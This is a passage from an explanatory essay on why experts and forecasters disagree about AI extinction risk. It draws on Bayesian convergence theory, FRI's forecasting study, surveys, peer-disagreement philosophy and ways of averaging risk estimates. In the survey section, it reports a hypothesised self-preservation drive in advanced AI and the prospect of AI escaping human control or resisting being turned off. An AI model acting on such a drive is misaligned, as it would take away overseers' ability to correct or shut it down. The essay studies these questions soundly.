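In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people with different priors can also come to agree. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, they showed that if two people watch the same stream of data indefinitely, their forecasts will converge if their priors meet a condition called absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, explain the condition as agreement about which events are possible. If you give an event a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the odds.

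Everyone in FRI's study gave catastrophe a nonzero probability, but that isn't enough to meet the condition, which also covers patterns that only an endless series of observations could reveal. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly half the time in the long run, and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Each accepts that any particular series of a thousand tosses could happen, but gives zero probability to the other's long-run average. However many tosses they see, the first will forecast a 50% chance of heads on the next one and the second 60%. Two people who were each certain of their own theory of how training shapes an AI's goals would keep disagreeing in the same way.

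The data are a bigger problem because, as Nielsen and Stewart explain, the theorem applies only if the evidence eventually settles every question on which the two people have an opinion. Observations of weak AI systems may never show how a system able to defeat humanity would behave, and extinction would end the observations. The theorem also doesn't limit how long agreement can take, so the two sides could satisfy every condition and still disagree in 2100.

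### What people rely on without a decisive test

People who can't settle a question by observation have to rely more on how they frame it. The skeptics in FRI's study thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose, for illustration, that there are six steps, each with a 50% chance. If catastrophe requires all six, its probability is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. If survival requires all six, the probability of catastrophe is about 98.4%. A forecaster has to choose between these framings before calculating anything.

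The skeptics' greater distrust of long theoretical arguments matters for the same reason. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to know whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse, and whether the trust comes from professional training or personality. It has only hints so far. The skeptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience.

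The strongest crux for each group was also whether trusted colleagues changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has not yet determined how much of this reflects respect for what those colleagues might have learned and how much is plain deference. Either way, an outsider shouldn't treat the views of the eleven people in a group as eleven independent opinions.

Some of the division comes from academic culture. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a related quarrel between people who work on AI's present harms, such as discrimination, and people who work on the danger of losing control of it. The first group grew out of research on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology, and the second out of control theory and a particular community devoted to reducing existential risk. Many members of the two groups have had little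 contact with each other. The groups disagree widely about how likely AI is to escape control, and each has accused the other of bad faith. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting everyone into two camps leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement with the other side makes their own side listen.

### Do skeptics simply not know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. They rated their familiarity with several technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI. They then read a short, randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again. Three of the four passages were warnings about technology or AI, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

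The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that developers could simply turn off a misbehaving system. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they were more familiar with AI safety terms. Of those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

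Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried read about AI safety.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% of respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what the term means.

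The random assignment provides a better test of cause and effect, and none of the passages made a statistically significant difference. Better information might still have an effect, since each person read a single excerpt for a few minutes and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. About 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. Still, unfamiliarity can't explain the views of the skeptics in FRI's study, who knew the other side's arguments well.

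### What the arguments disagree about

*Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025 and had a major revision in September 2026, examines what people say rather than what they know. It covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two AI models separately broke down each guest's argument about AI into premises, and a third combined their results. For existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and classified 82% as reaching contradictory conclusions. They then searched those pairs for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

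| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual, about the present or past | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| About values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, who considers permanent control of superintelligence impossible, illustrate why the disagreement persists. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, with each person's AI assistant blocking hostile AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy answers that one unrecoverable failure would be enough, and compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. More facts about today's AI would not settle this, because each could fit the same facts into his own causal model.

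The percentages apply to one podcast, whose host chose the guests. Most of the guests never debated each other, and might have agreed more if they had. The AI models also had to fill in premises that speakers left unsaid, including 42.5% of the premises about values. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, so the first stage, in which the models took arguments apart, seems reliable. The reviewers did not check how the models classified the disagreements. The study's agreement with FRI still makes its main finding more convincing.

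### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have written a lot about what to do when someone as capable as you, with the same evidence, reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers, because each has evidence of having made a mistake. In 2007, Adam Elga defended a similar position, now known as the equal weight view, that you should give an equal's judgment as much weight as your own.

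Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that the original evidence still matters. If it supports $43, the friend who added correctly has better reason for confidence than the one who made a mistake. But both friends think they added correctly, so advice to trust your own sound reasoning is hard to follow. Kelly later gave the other person's opinion more weight, but still held that it doesn't cancel the original evidence.

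Nielsen and Stewart raise a different doubt about giving way to someone who disagrees. If two rational people can see the same evidence and disagree without either making a mistake, disagreement alone isn't a sign of error. Their argument applies better to AI risk than to a restaurant bill, which has one right answer that both friends could check.

Geoffrey Hinton partly defers to people who disagree with him about the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares cite his independent personal estimate that AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone. Hinton has said that his better-known figure of 10–20% takes into account the opinions of people who think the risk is lower.

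All of this assumes that you know who your equals are. The friends know from previous dinners how often each gets the sum right, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes. In FRI's 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions showed no clear relationship to views on long-term risk.

People tend to judge each other's reliability by their answers to related questions. Elga noticed this in disputes over abortion, where opponents usually disagree about so many connected questions that neither considers the other equally reliable on the subject. A concerned forecaster who thinks skeptics are wrong about AI's goals, the speed of progress and the value of theory will see little reason to defer to them, and skeptics can dismiss concerned forecasters the same way. An outsider who tries to pick the more reliable group by its views on these questions is already taking a side in the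 dispute.

### Judging the arguments directly

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that readers examine both sides' arguments and decide for themselves. They treat the lack of consensus as a sign that the field is immature. Nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear war risked catastrophe, they say, but the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for work behind modern AI are split two to one on the danger of AI. Because AI companies can build powerful systems without understanding how they work, this immaturity doesn't offer the reassurance it normally would. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, could not have built a bomb.

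That is a good reason not to take comfort from the disagreement, but the disagreement is weaker evidence of how large the danger is. An immature field would probably be divided whether or not AI was going to be catastrophic, so the likelihood ratio for the two outcomes is close to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that disagreement among experts doesn't establish their thesis.

Yudkowsky and Soares's advice is most useful for the parts of the dispute that a reader can check. In an evening, a reader can find out whether recent models have broken into real systems and whether an argument relies on an unstated premise. Estimating the whole risk is harder. Participants in FRI's study spent eight weeks following that advice, and their estimates still differed by more than a hundredfold. A reader who feels certain after one book should probably suspect that the certainty comes from the book's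 persuasiveness.

### Averaging the two estimates

An outsider who can't choose could take an average, but the answer depends heavily on the method. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is (20 + 0.12) ÷ 2, or about 10.1%. The other common method averages the logarithms of the odds:

average log odds = [ln(0.25) + ln(0.0012)] ÷ 2 ≈ (−1.39 − 6.72) ÷ 2 ≈ −4.06

That corresponds to odds of about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7%.

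| Estimates to combine | Arithmetic mean | Mean of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% (FRI's 2023 groups) | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.0000001% (with the lowest starting estimate among the skeptics) | 10.0% | 0.0016% |
| 3% and 0.38% (AI experts and superforecasters in 2022, extinction only) | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The arithmetic mean suits an outsider who thinks one of the two groups' estimates is correct and considers both equally likely. It depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. An outsider who gave the concerned group only a 4.4% chance of being right would still arrive at an estimate of 1%.

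The mean of log odds treats the two estimates more like noisy measurements of the same thing. It is also easy to update, because an observation that doubles everyone's odds doubles the odds of the average too. But one extremely confident person can pull it almost to zero, as the second row shows, and a single forecast of exactly 0% would make it zero.

Neither method corrects for a poor selection of people. FRI recruited its 2023 groups because they disagreed, and averaging the 2022 groups gives much lower figures. The arithmetic mean seems better for someone whose uncertainty is about which group to believe, but the resulting 10.1% describes that person's uncertainty and is not an expert estimate.

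### Deferring to one group

Deferring to the concerned group makes sense if knowledge of AI matters most. Its members have thought about the danger for longer, and AI experts predicted AI benchmark results better than superforecasters did. However, people who find the arguments for danger convincing are more likely to go into AI safety, so a high estimate among safety researchers partly reflects who joined the field. Deferring to the superforecasters is also problematic, because they earned their reputation on short-range questions.

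Ezra Karger of FRI suggests using both experts and accurate forecasters as reference points. He told Rodriguez and Harris in an interview that both groups might be wrong, but that published numbers let people say where they differ. A politician who supports an AI law could then say whether it would still be worthwhile if the risk were 0.12%.

### Policies that both sides can support

Many skeptics did not find their own estimates comforting. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Another saw no reason why a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt a different policy response than a 1% chance.

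The second skeptic is right about some policies, which we can identify by comparing what each group should expect a policy to achieve. The figures below are for a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, and they leave out future generations.

| | Concerned (20%) | Skeptical (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1.6 billion | 9.6 million |
| Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by a tenth | 160 million | 960,000 |
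| Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by half | 800 million | 4.8 million |

If mandatory safety testing would cut the risk by a tenth but do as much harm to society as 100,000 deaths, both groups should support it. Now suppose a long halt to AI development would cut the risk by half but delay medical advances that would have saved 50 million people. The concerned group, which puts the risk at 20%, should support the halt, and the skeptics, who put it at 0.12%, should oppose it. The effects of both policies are invented, and the two sides might not agree on them, but the difference between their risk estimates matters mainly for policies that would do a lot of harm.

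Experts agree to some extent on less demanding precautions. In Field's survey, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% said that safety work often wastes time. Since 43% called the risks overstated, at least a fifth of the sample apparently thought the risks were overstated but still worth researchers' concern. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps they describe both want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals.

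If the concerned group is right, though, measures that a skeptic would also accept could leave most of the danger in place, and waiting for agreement on further measures would be risky.

Agreement among most developers may not be enough either, because any one of them could go ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* deals with this problem. Suppose ten companies independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to build, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A company that finds it is the only one willing to proceed should take the others' reluctance as evidence that it is mistaken, much as a sensible bidder at an auction keeps in mind that the winner is often the person who overestimated the prize. If companies can't be relied on to do that, the rule has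 to bind all of them, including the most optimistic.
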